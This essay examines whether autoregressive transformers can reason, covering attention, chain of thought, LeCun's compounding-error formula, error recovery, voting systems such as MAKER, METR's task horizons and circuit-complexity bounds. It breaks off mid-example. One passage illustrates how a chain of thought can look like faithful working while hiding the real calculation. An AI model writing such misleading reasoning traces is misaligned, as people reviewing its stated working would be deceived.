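# Can Autoregressive Transformers Reason in Principle? The Arguments, the Proofs and the Evidence of Early Image Generators

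## What an autoregressive transformer does, and what "reason in principle" can mean

An autoregressive transformer is a neural network that produces a sequence, usually of text, one piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the pieces before it. Most chatbots of the 2020s work this way. So did DALL·E, the image generator whose avocado-shaped armchairs persuaded many people in January 2021 that such models grasp concepts. Researchers have long disagreed about whether these models can reason. Some, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, hold that piece-by-piece generation is the wrong kind of process for reasoning, however large the model. Others point to the hard problems that these systems solve and consider the question settled. The two camps are often answering different questions, which are easier to tell apart once we know how the model works.

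### From text to probabilities

A transformer's input is a list of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, rather than letters or words as such. A separate program splits the text into tokens beforehand. A common way of building the vocabulary goes back to *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015), which aimed to help translation systems handle words they had not seen in training. The method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into a new symbol. On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it soon builds "low" and "er", so the unseen word "lower" splits into those two tokens. In some image generators, a token is a code for a patch of the picture.

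The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Then come the layers, which Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, set out in a standard form. Each layer begins with attention, the step in which positions exchange information. Three learned linear maps give every position a query, a key and a value. For a given position with query q, the network takes the dot product of q with the key kⱼ of each position j, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, and rescales the results into positive weights that add up to one:

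weight on position j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

The layer averages all the values using these weights, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the position's own vector. Several such "heads" run in parallel. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the weight on later positions to zero, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, which completes the layer.

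Each layer processes all positions at once, and engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model. For the experiments in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with six layers, eight heads per layer, vectors of 512 numbers and 25 million adjustable weights. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. A longer input makes the pass wider but not deeper, since ten tokens and ten thousand tokens go through the same six layers.

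### The loop

To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence, until a special end token comes up. The word "autoregressive" refers to this feeding back of output as input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write it in one line, with Sₖ for the sequence after k rounds, M for the network together with the random draw, and ⊕ for "append":

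Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Only the tokens carry over from one round to the next. Real systems also store some intermediate results to save work, but the network would otherwise recompute these from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person working on a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they may add one word to the board before each reset. Such a person could still solve long problems by writing down partial results.

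A model can do the same by writing a chain of thought, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the final output. One of the paper's problems concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples in its prompt contained only questions and answers, the model gave 27. When they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The idea grew out of earlier experiments with "scratchpads", and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) it has since become a standard way of prompting. Developers now also train models to write such steps without being prompted to. So "can a transformer do this?" can be asked about a single forward pass or about the loop with room to write, and the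 answers can differ.

### Why the formula settles nothing

Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). It is tempting to read this as the signature of a shallow machine, one that only ever looks a single step ahead. But the formula is just the chain rule of probability. By the definition of conditional probability p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a), and the rest is repetition. It holds for every distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, draw the consequence: for any distribution there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly when sampled token by token. Imagine a source that, given any provable theorem, always returns a flawless proof. That source has a next-token form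 too.

The chain rule does not guarantee that a feasible machine can compute the factors. The exact value of p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) depends on everything that might still follow. Checking a finished crossword is easy, but finding out whether a half-filled grid can be completed may take a long search, and the right probabilities for the next letter depend on the answer. Strobl and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Lin and others about this problem. If P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find), there is a set of strings that no fast next-token model can generate, even though a computer can quickly check whether a string belongs to it. This limit applies to any fast next-token predictor, whatever its architecture, and nobody expects people to solve such problems quickly either. An argument that transformers in particular cannot reason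 needs a premise about transformers, or about how engineers train them.

### Five cups

A small puzzle makes the rest concrete. Five cups, A to E, stand in slots 1 to 5. Someone gives a list of swaps, each naming two slots whose cups change places, and asks where every cup ends up. Here are four swaps worked by hand:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
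| Swap 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swap 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Swap 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| Swap 1 and 5 | A | D | E | B | C |

Cup A goes from slot 1 to slot 3, then to slot 5, then back to slot 1. The order of the swaps matters, because making the first two in the opposite order would change the final row to C D A B E. No single swap is hard to follow. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, which usually read one event correctly but have difficulty when the state depends on every event so far.

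The puzzle is a version of one in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024), where the objects are balls. The paper uses it because many other tasks can encode shuffles of five objects, including following the pieces in a chess game from a list of start and end squares, working out what a computer program does to its variables, and keeping track of who holds what in a story. New instances are also easy to make. Five slots allow ten different swaps, so there are 10,000 lists of four swaps, few enough to memorise, and 10²⁰ lists of twenty, which no training set could cover.

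### Three claims in one phrase

"Transformers can reason" can mean three things about a given task. It may mean that the task is expressible, so some setting of the weights gives the right answers. It may mean that the task is learnable, so a realistic training method finds such a setting from a realistic amount of data. Or it may mean that the systems people use today do the task reliably. Training cannot find a setting that doesn't exist, which is why Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. But the fact that a task is expressible is very little evidence that it is learnable or that today's systems do it reliably.

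Theorists have shown, under standard conjectures, that a transformer can track five cups through any number of shuffles if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the length of the list of shuffles. Kraus and colleagues trained their small networks on this puzzle, with the steps written out, and tested them on lists up to twice as long as any in training. With the plain format, the networks did not carry the method over to the longer lists. When each position had its own marker token, the method worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and it worked better still when the steps also recorded what had changed. Weights that solve the puzzle therefore exist, but whether training found anything close to them depended on the layout of the examples.

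A failed training run does not show that the right weights don't exist. The standard example is parity: whether a string contains an even number of 1s (or whether a list of swaps has even length). Strobl and colleagues report a set of experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity for strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Yet Chiang and Cholak proved in 2022 that a transformer with a simple change to its architecture can recognise patterns of this kind, as *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (2023) notes.

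Existing systems are the easiest to test, but their results are also the easiest to over-interpret. Kraus and colleagues also gave the cups puzzle to three older open models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. Numbering the items in the prompt generally raised the scores, especially on longer lists. Without the numbers, some scores on long lists fell below random guessing because the models stopped following the instructions. The weights were identical in both conditions, so the low scores did not measure what those weights could do. High scores can mislead too. Trained models often learn shortcuts that work at the lengths they have seen and fail at longer ones, so a model that gets every list of ten swaps right may have no method for a hundred. Its success on ten swaps also doesn't refute a theorem about lists of unlimited length.

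### Two standards for "reason"

We still need to define "reason". By one standard, based only on output, a system reasons if it correctly answers new problems that take several dependent steps. The problems must be new so that a system can't pass by using the memorised table of 10,000 lists, and the steps must be dependent so that a single lookup isn't enough. The other standard also requires the right kind of inner process.

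Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues from the process standard. The definitions of reasoning he surveys mostly describe thinking about something logically and systematically. He argues that a language model is a fixed mapping from the most recent tokens to probabilities for the next one (a Markov kernel), and that training fits this mapping to data without enforcing any logic. If renaming the cups makes the model answer incorrectly, its earlier right answers reflected regularities in the data. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues similarly and calls the result a "compelling illusion" of structured inference.

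The Markov description doesn't rule out reasoning any more than the chain rule does, because any computer with finite memory fits it, including one running a theorem prover whose every step is valid. Højer's point about irrelevant changes is better because it is testable, and he proposes ways to measure how much such changes shift a model's output. The test is demanding, though, because people regularly fail it. Tversky and Kahneman, whom he cites for the principle that a rational decision-maker ignores such changes, are famous for showing this.

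In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) take the opposite view. They argue that a model does a form of reasoning when it imitates thinking out loud, tests the path it has produced and revises it, even though it lacks common sense and grounding in the world and is brittle as a result. They accept most of what critics say about the process but deny that it settles whether the model reasons.

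Examining a model's internals can make the process standard less subjective. In Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick describes the aim as finding internal structure that plays a causal role in a model's behaviour. Her group found a single vector that makes a model retrieve "Paris" when added to a question about France and "Warsaw" when added to one about Poland, even though memorising each answer separately would have been easy.

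Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did this in detail for the shuffling puzzle. They trained transformers to predict the arrangement after every move, checked at which layer a simple classifier could read the arrangement off the internal vectors, and replaced some of those vectors with ones from a different list to see whether the answer changed. They found no sign of the row-by-row method in the table above. Some networks learned to combine neighbouring moves. In the worked example, the first two swaps together send the cup in slot 1 to slot 5, the one in 5 to 3 and the one in 3 to 1. The last two exchange 2 with 4 and 1 with 5. Applying the first result and then the second gives A D E B C. Each layer doubles the number of moves combined, so a thousand swaps need about ten layers. Other networks first worked out whether the total rearrangement was even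 or odd, which cuts the 120 possible rows to 60, and then found the rest by a similar grouping that tended to be less robust on long lists. Chance largely decided which method a training run produced.

Grouping is exact, and a mathematician might well prefer it to going row by row. Anyone who denies that it is reasoning because a person with real cups would do otherwise is requiring reasoning to resemble what people do, in addition to being logical and systematic. The even-or-odd method is harder to classify because it combines a sound first step with something closer to a rule of thumb.

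Reading a model's written steps cannot replace this kind of work. A chain of thought that lists the row after each swap looks just like the hand calculation, but Levy and colleagues use a simple sequence to show that this resemblance proves little. The Catalan numbers run 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each from the ones before it. Someone who sees only the numbers cannot tell what calculation produced them. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 before using it. It would still reach 42, but its notes would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

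## The argument that errors compound with every token

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models concerns what happens over many rounds of the loop. It fits on one slide of a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), which declares such models "doomed". The slide shows a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each new token has some probability e of taking the sequence out of the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

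P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun adds that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, he was still showing the formula in September 2025, by then with the qualifier "assuming independence of errors".

For any fixed e above zero, the probability (1 − e)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. It falls to one half after roughly 0.69/e tokens. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates this half-life as about 70 tokens when e is 1% and about 700, or roughly a page of English, when e is 0.1%. At 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. For a 10,000-token answer to have a 90% chance of containing no errors, the error rate can be no higher than about one in 95,000 tokens.

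The same algebra can also be read as good news. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, adopt LeCun's assumptions and solve for the length H at which a model with accuracy p per step still succeeds with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference on a short test, but it makes H ten times longer. To establish a permanent limit, LeCun would have to show that e cannot keep falling, and neither the slide nor the formula gives a reason why it can't.

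### Constant, independent, never repaired

Miranda identifies three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption".

Strictly, he could do without it. Write eₜ for the probability of a first error at token t, given that there has been none so far. The probability of no error in n tokens is

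(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

which is the chain rule again and holds however the errors are related. What matters is how eₜ behaves as the answer gets longer. If it stays at 1%, we get LeCun's curve. If it starts at 1% and falls in proportion to 1/t, the chance of a clean run of 1,000 tokens is 93%.

An average error rate can also mislead. Suppose a model never errs on half of the questions people ask and errs on 2% of tokens on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but about half of its 1,000-token answers are correct, rather than the one in 23,000 that the formula gives for a uniform 1% rate. In the interview, Fridman asked whether there might be a "gravitational pull towards the truth", since the training text presumably contains more truth than error. LeCun answered that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions form an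 enormous long tail. He said that swapping a few words of a prompt for their equivalents in another language can be enough to produce nonsense. That may well be right, but this objection concerns which questions a model can answer rather than how errors grow with the length of an answer. A model that answers common questions correctly for pages but fails strange ones at the first token has a serious weakness, though its errors don't follow (1 − e)ⁿ.

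The assumption that errors are never repaired depends on which sequences belong in the smaller tree. If it contains every sequence that could still end in the right answer, a sequence that leaves can't come back, but very few mistakes count as leaving. A model working on the cafeteria problem could write 23 − 20 = 4, then "no, that's 3", and still finish with 9. If the tree contains only sequences without a mistake, e is larger, but (1 − e)ⁿ is then the probability of making no mistakes, not of answering correctly. The formula looks very damaging only if we combine the larger e from the second definition with the first definition's condition that a sequence outside the tree can't end in the right answer.

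Most answers also have many correct phrasings. "So 9 apples are left" and "the answer is 9" are both correct, though they differ from the first word. LeCun allows for this, since his tree of correct answers has many branches. But nobody can therefore estimate e by counting how often a model departs from a reference text.

### Adding a way back

Miranda's alternative is a chain with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back. Let r be the probability that an off-track sequence returns at the next token, and aₙ the probability of being on track after n tokens. Then

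aₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)·aₙ + r·(1 − aₙ)

Starting on track, this works out to

aₙ = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

The second term dies away and the first does not. With e at 1% throughout, the probability of being on track is:

| Tokens | No recovery (LeCun) | r = 0.1% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 39% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 91% |

All three columns use the same error rate. Even when the recovery rate is a tenth of the error rate, the curve levels off at 9%, some two thousand times higher than LeCun's figure for 1,000 tokens. The model is crude because some mistakes are final, such as deleting the only copy of a file or submitting a wrong answer. If final mistakes occur at a steady rate, the chance of success does decay exponentially with the length of the task. But then the e in the formula should be the rate of final mistakes, which may be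 far below the rate of all mistakes.

Language models do sometimes recover from errors, as an informal test in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) shows. Given the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", a small Llama 3 model retracted the claim and named Facebook in one attempt, but continued with the false premise in others. A few prompts are not enough to estimate r, but one retraction shows that r isn't always zero.

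An external checker can let a model recover from errors. For example, when a model writes a formal proof, the type-checker of the proof language Lean can reject an invalid step, and the model can try again. With a perfect checker, a 10% error rate per step increases the number of attempts by about 11% but does not reduce correctness, provided that the model can eventually find a valid step. Miranda concludes that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, and proposes an experiment to fit both curves to data. The post reports no results from it.

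### Adding up numbers for a long time

Sinha and colleagues measured how errors accumulate. They used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failure would be a failure to carry out instructions. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, it gets one or more of these words and must look up their values and add them to a running total.

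In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families got one word per turn and had to give the new total without writing any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, with 32 billion weights, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. Its error rate was rising, because a constant rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect start.

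To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that were all correct, or with a set in which a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the smaller models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they also got worse when some were wrong. The paper calls this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A network trained to continue text plausibly tends to follow a run of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

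This counts against the assumption that errors are independent, but it favours LeCun's argument, because a model that makes more mistakes after earlier ones does worse than (1 − e)ⁿ predicts from its early accuracy. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the training rewarded success at the task instead of plausible continuation, and the working from earlier turns was no longer in the context. Deleting old turns also helped models without this training, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

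The paper's last experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the formula. It measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even very large models managed no more than about six. With it, the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If e were a fixed property of a model, writing more tokens could only lower its chance of being right. Here the extra tokens greatly raised that chance, because each one made the next step easier. Assuming a constant error rate, GPT-5's result works out to about one error in 10,000 additions, each of which may take several tokens.

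The task is narrow, and Sinha and colleagues note that success on it doesn't guarantee success on real work. Their main score also gives no credit for a mistake that the model later fixes, which amounts to assuming that errors are never repaired. Still, other tests show decay of roughly the shape LeCun predicted. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted several curves to 10,664 runs of language models on tasks of increasing length. A constant loss per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance followed a threshold or a cliff, and strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length.

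### A million moves without a mistake

If errors compound and models don't always notice them, a system built around the model can correct them. The clearest demonstration is MAKER, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Earlier tests asked language models to write out the whole solution, and success collapsed beyond five or six disks (31 or 63 moves). MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

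The system makes a fresh call to the model for every move. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Since the prompt includes none of the earlier working, the model has no history of mistakes to imitate.

MAKER also samples several answers for each move and accepts one only when it is k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer comes up with probability p, and all errors fall on a single rival (the worst case), the accepted answer is correct with probability

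1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing the whole task is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. With k = 1, the first answer wins, which gives LeCun's formula. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the order of magnitude that Meyerson and colleagues found for short responses, the chance of getting about a million moves right is then less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁵. With k = 2 it is 35%, and with k = 3 it is 99.9%. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total computation grows slightly faster than the number of moves.

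The calculations assume that samples don't all make the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two independent runs never erred on the same move. MAKER also discards any response that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because long responses tended to be wrong more often. Beyond about 700 tokens, the model erred roughly one time in ten. The full run used a winning margin of three votes and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training for long reasoning. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

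Voting has to happen at every step for this to work. Over 10,000 moves, the same model would produce a fully correct sample only about once in 22,000 tries, so a correct answer would rarely have another to match it. That may be why Sinha and colleagues gained so little from taking a majority vote on whole answers in the adding task.

LeCun could reply that a million separate calls and a voting program are the "major redesign" he asked for. In a sense they are, but the network is the same autoregressive transformer, and every chatbot already uses an ordinary program to draw the tokens. A more serious reservation is that the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Each step also had one right answer, so that votes could match exactly, and had to be easy enough for that answer to be the most common one. If the model's most common answer is wrong, voting makes the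 error more certain. So MAKER shows that compounding errors can be overcome in tasks that people know how to divide into small steps, but not that a model can divide up the task itself.

### Half-lives measured in human time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, provides evidence from more realistic work. Agents are language models that a program connects to tools such as a command line. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's "time horizon". METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

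The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a formula very like LeCun's fits these data. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and that the horizon for 99% success is a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR had found an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the noise. He suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

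This is the best empirical support so far for LeCun's curve, although the unit is a minute of human work rather than a token. The difference matters because at an error rate of 0.1% per token without repair, half of all attempts would fail within about 500 words, and an agent doing an hour's worth of programming usually has to write far more than that.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data allowed the risk to change during a task by modelling the chance of success as exp(−(t/c)ᵏ), where t is the task's length, c sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The risk is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is lower. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord reports k values around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the chance of success is 0.1%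 with a constant rate, 6% with a k of 0.6 and about 20% with a k of 0.37.

But a falling curve need not mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the risky ones drop out of the successes first, and the average risk falls even though the risk within every task is constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's success curves alone can't rule it out, and so turns to repeated attempts at the same task. How often two attempts both succeed gives information about how much tasks of equal length differ. Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk within tasks for any model, and the risk seemed to rise for the five strongest models in one of METR's data releases. This apparent rise depends on assumptions that the data can't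 confirm, and it disappears in the later release when only tasks with directly measured human times are included. It might also just mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. Nobody yet knows how the risk changes within a task.

LeCun's conclusion depends less on the shape of the decline in success than on how the failure rate has changed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. In spring 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. On Ord's original model, an increase from 59 minutes to 16 hours means the risk of failure fell from about 1.2% to 0.07% per minute of human work. Each model's success rate can decline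 exponentially with task length while newer models manage longer and longer tasks. Better recovery may account for some of the gain. METR's researchers read through failed runs and saw that a newer model was much more likely than GPT-4 to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating it. The 80% horizons were still four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so an agent that often succeeds at a long task may be unreliable at a much shorter one.

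### A limit on reliability

Suppose that a model tracks the five cups with a 1% chance of error at each swap and never corrects itself. After 100 swaps it is right 37% of the time. A random guess among the 120 possible arrangements would be right less than 1% of the time, so the model is following the cups but sometimes making mistakes. By the standard based on output, it reasons, but too unreliably to depend on. The formula doesn't apply to the other standard, because it doesn't describe what happens inside a step.

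The argument also isn't specific to transformers. It applies to a clerk adding a long column of figures and to a computer whose memory chips occasionally flip a bit. Meyerson and colleagues make the comparison with computers, which we treat as exact only because engineers build in error correction. Sawtell-Rickson points out that the world models LeCun prefers, which predict step by step how a situation will develop, would drift for the same reason.

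If a program draws tokens at random, e can never be zero. The usual formula for turning a network's output into probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability, so the program will eventually draw a wrong one. But a program can instead take the most probable token each time, and then a model makes no errors if its weights always rank the right token first. The theoretical result that a transformer can track five cups through any number of swaps, given room to write, describes such weights. It does not establish whether training finds them, or whether training on other people's correct text harms a model that must continue from its own mistakes.

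Compounding error is therefore a good reason to distrust long unchecked outputs, but it doesn't show that autoregressive models can't reason. LeCun has another argument that does concern reasoning, which is that a transformer uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question.

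## What a single forward pass cannot compute

On a later slide of his Harvard lecture, LeCun objects that autoregressive models have a "constant number of computational steps between input and output". He infers that their representational power is weak and that they do not really reason. For example, a six-layer network that must answer in one word has six layers to work out whether 7 is odd, and the same six to work out whether five cups are back in their starting order after a thousand swaps.

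A longer prompt gets more computation, since attention compares every pair of positions, but the extra work happens in parallel. The number of sequential steps is still fixed by the number of layers. Many long tasks can be done within this limit, such as counting how often a word occurs in a book. LeCun's argument depends on there being tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before, and no way of dividing the work avoids this. Whether such tasks exist is a mathematical question, and theorists have made a lot of progress towards answering it.

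### Distracting the heads

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) contains one of the first exact results. Hahn studied parity (whether a string has an even number of 1s) and nested brackets, where "([])" is correct and "([)]" is not. Both are simple versions of tasks that language requires. Deciding whether a string of nested negations amounts to a yes or a no is a parity problem, and linguists have long used nested brackets to model phrases inside phrases.

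Hahn's stronger result concerns "hard" attention, where each head takes its value from the single highest-scoring position instead of averaging over all of them. The proof starts with the first layer and fixes a few input positions to tokens that score very highly, so that the heads attend to those positions whatever the rest of the input contains. Hahn proves that fixing a small share of a long input is enough to do this for every head in a layer, and then repeats the step for the next layer. By the end, the output depends on at most c tokens, where c doesn't grow with the length of the input, while 90% of the tokens (or any other share below 100%) are still free to vary. Flipping a free token that the output doesn't depend on changes the parity but not the output.

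For brackets, Hahn first fills the opening fifth of the string with "(" and the closing fifth with ")". The middle can still make the whole string balanced or unbalanced, but the network's output depends on only a few of the middle tokens. This argument doesn't work for some patterns. For example, a head can check whether a string contains only 1s by searching for a 0, since a single 0 anywhere means it doesn't.

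Hahn proved a weaker result for real transformers, which average over positions. Changing one token in an input of length n moves the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so on long inputs the even and odd cases produce nearly identical final vectors. The network therefore can't give them confidently different probabilities. This limits confidence but not accuracy, because a network that gave the right answer a probability of 50.001% every time would always be right if the program chose the most probable token. Hahn explains that he stopped there because proving that such transformers can't evaluate logical formulas perfectly would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

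Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a slightly modified transformer can recognise patterns like parity. For brackets, *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers that recognises correctly nested strings of any length, with any number of bracket types, if the nesting goes no deeper than D. A network with two layers of ordinary attention can generate such strings. So the difficulty lies in unlimited nesting, which is rare in anything people write. The paper also proves that the precision of the network's numbers must grow at least with the logarithm of the input length, even for brackets nested only two deep.

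### From layers to circuits

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) bounds everything a transformer can compute in one pass, rather than identifying single tasks it can't do. It compares transformers with circuits of threshold gates, each of which takes any number of bits and tests whether at least k of them, or at most k, are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length and the depth (the longest path from input to output) stays constant.

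Shallow circuits can compute parity, which is whether the number of "on" inputs is even or odd. For four light switches, a circuit can use four gates to test whether at least one switch is on, at most one, at least three, and at most three. Exactly two of these tests succeed if an even number of switches is on, and exactly three succeed if the number is odd. A fifth gate that checks for three or more successes therefore computes parity. The same pattern works for any number of switches with no extra depth.

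The theorem covers any transformer with a fixed number of layers whose internal numbers have at most c·log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. The proof replaces the network with a circuit, piece by piece. A function of c·log n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can contain a complete table of its values and look up the right row with gates three deep. Such tables can handle the attention score of each pair of positions, the rescaling of the weights and the feed-forward networks. The one remaining operation is the sum over all positions, and threshold circuits can add n short numbers, with the same rounding as the network, in some fixed depth s. A transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

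3 + (9 + 2s)·d

The input length n doesn't appear in this formula. The proof also doesn't depend on the exact formula for attention, so it would still apply to a model with a better way of scoring positions.

Most of the technical work is showing that one small program can print the right circuit for every input length, a condition called uniformity. Without it, the class would include problems that no computer can solve, and the theorem would be hard to interpret. The assumption about precision is reasonable, since log n is only 11 bits for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later extended the bound to precision far beyond anything practical.

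If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, then in one pass such a transformer can't solve every system of linear equations or determine, for every set of simple if-then rules, whether the rules are consistent. Engineers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the layers process all positions in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this parallelism also limits what transformers can compute, and any equally parallel architecture will probably have similar limits. Merrill and colleagues later proved the same bound for several state-space models, a rival family designed to keep a running memory of what it has read. The bound doesn't apply to a traditional recurrent network, which updates its memory after every token in a way that can't be parallelised like this, even though it can also produce text one token at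 a time. So although LeCun directs the argument at autoregressive models, it is really about parallel processing.

### Logic with cups

Whether a fixed number of layers can track five cups depends on whether the circuit class NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, which it contains. Most theorists believe it is, but no one has proved it. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve when the number of gates is polynomial in the input length and the depth grows with its logarithm. A problem is "complete" for NC¹ if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be turned into it by a simple translation. Barrington proved in 1989 that following arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC¹, and Merrill and colleagues build on his theorem.

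It may seem odd that shuffling cups can stand in for logic. Barrington's trick uses two moves. P sends the cup in slot 1 to slot 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Q sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Now take two statements, x and y, and write a list of instructions:

1. If x is true, do P.
2. If y is true, do Q.
3. If x is true, undo P.
4. If y is true, undo Q.

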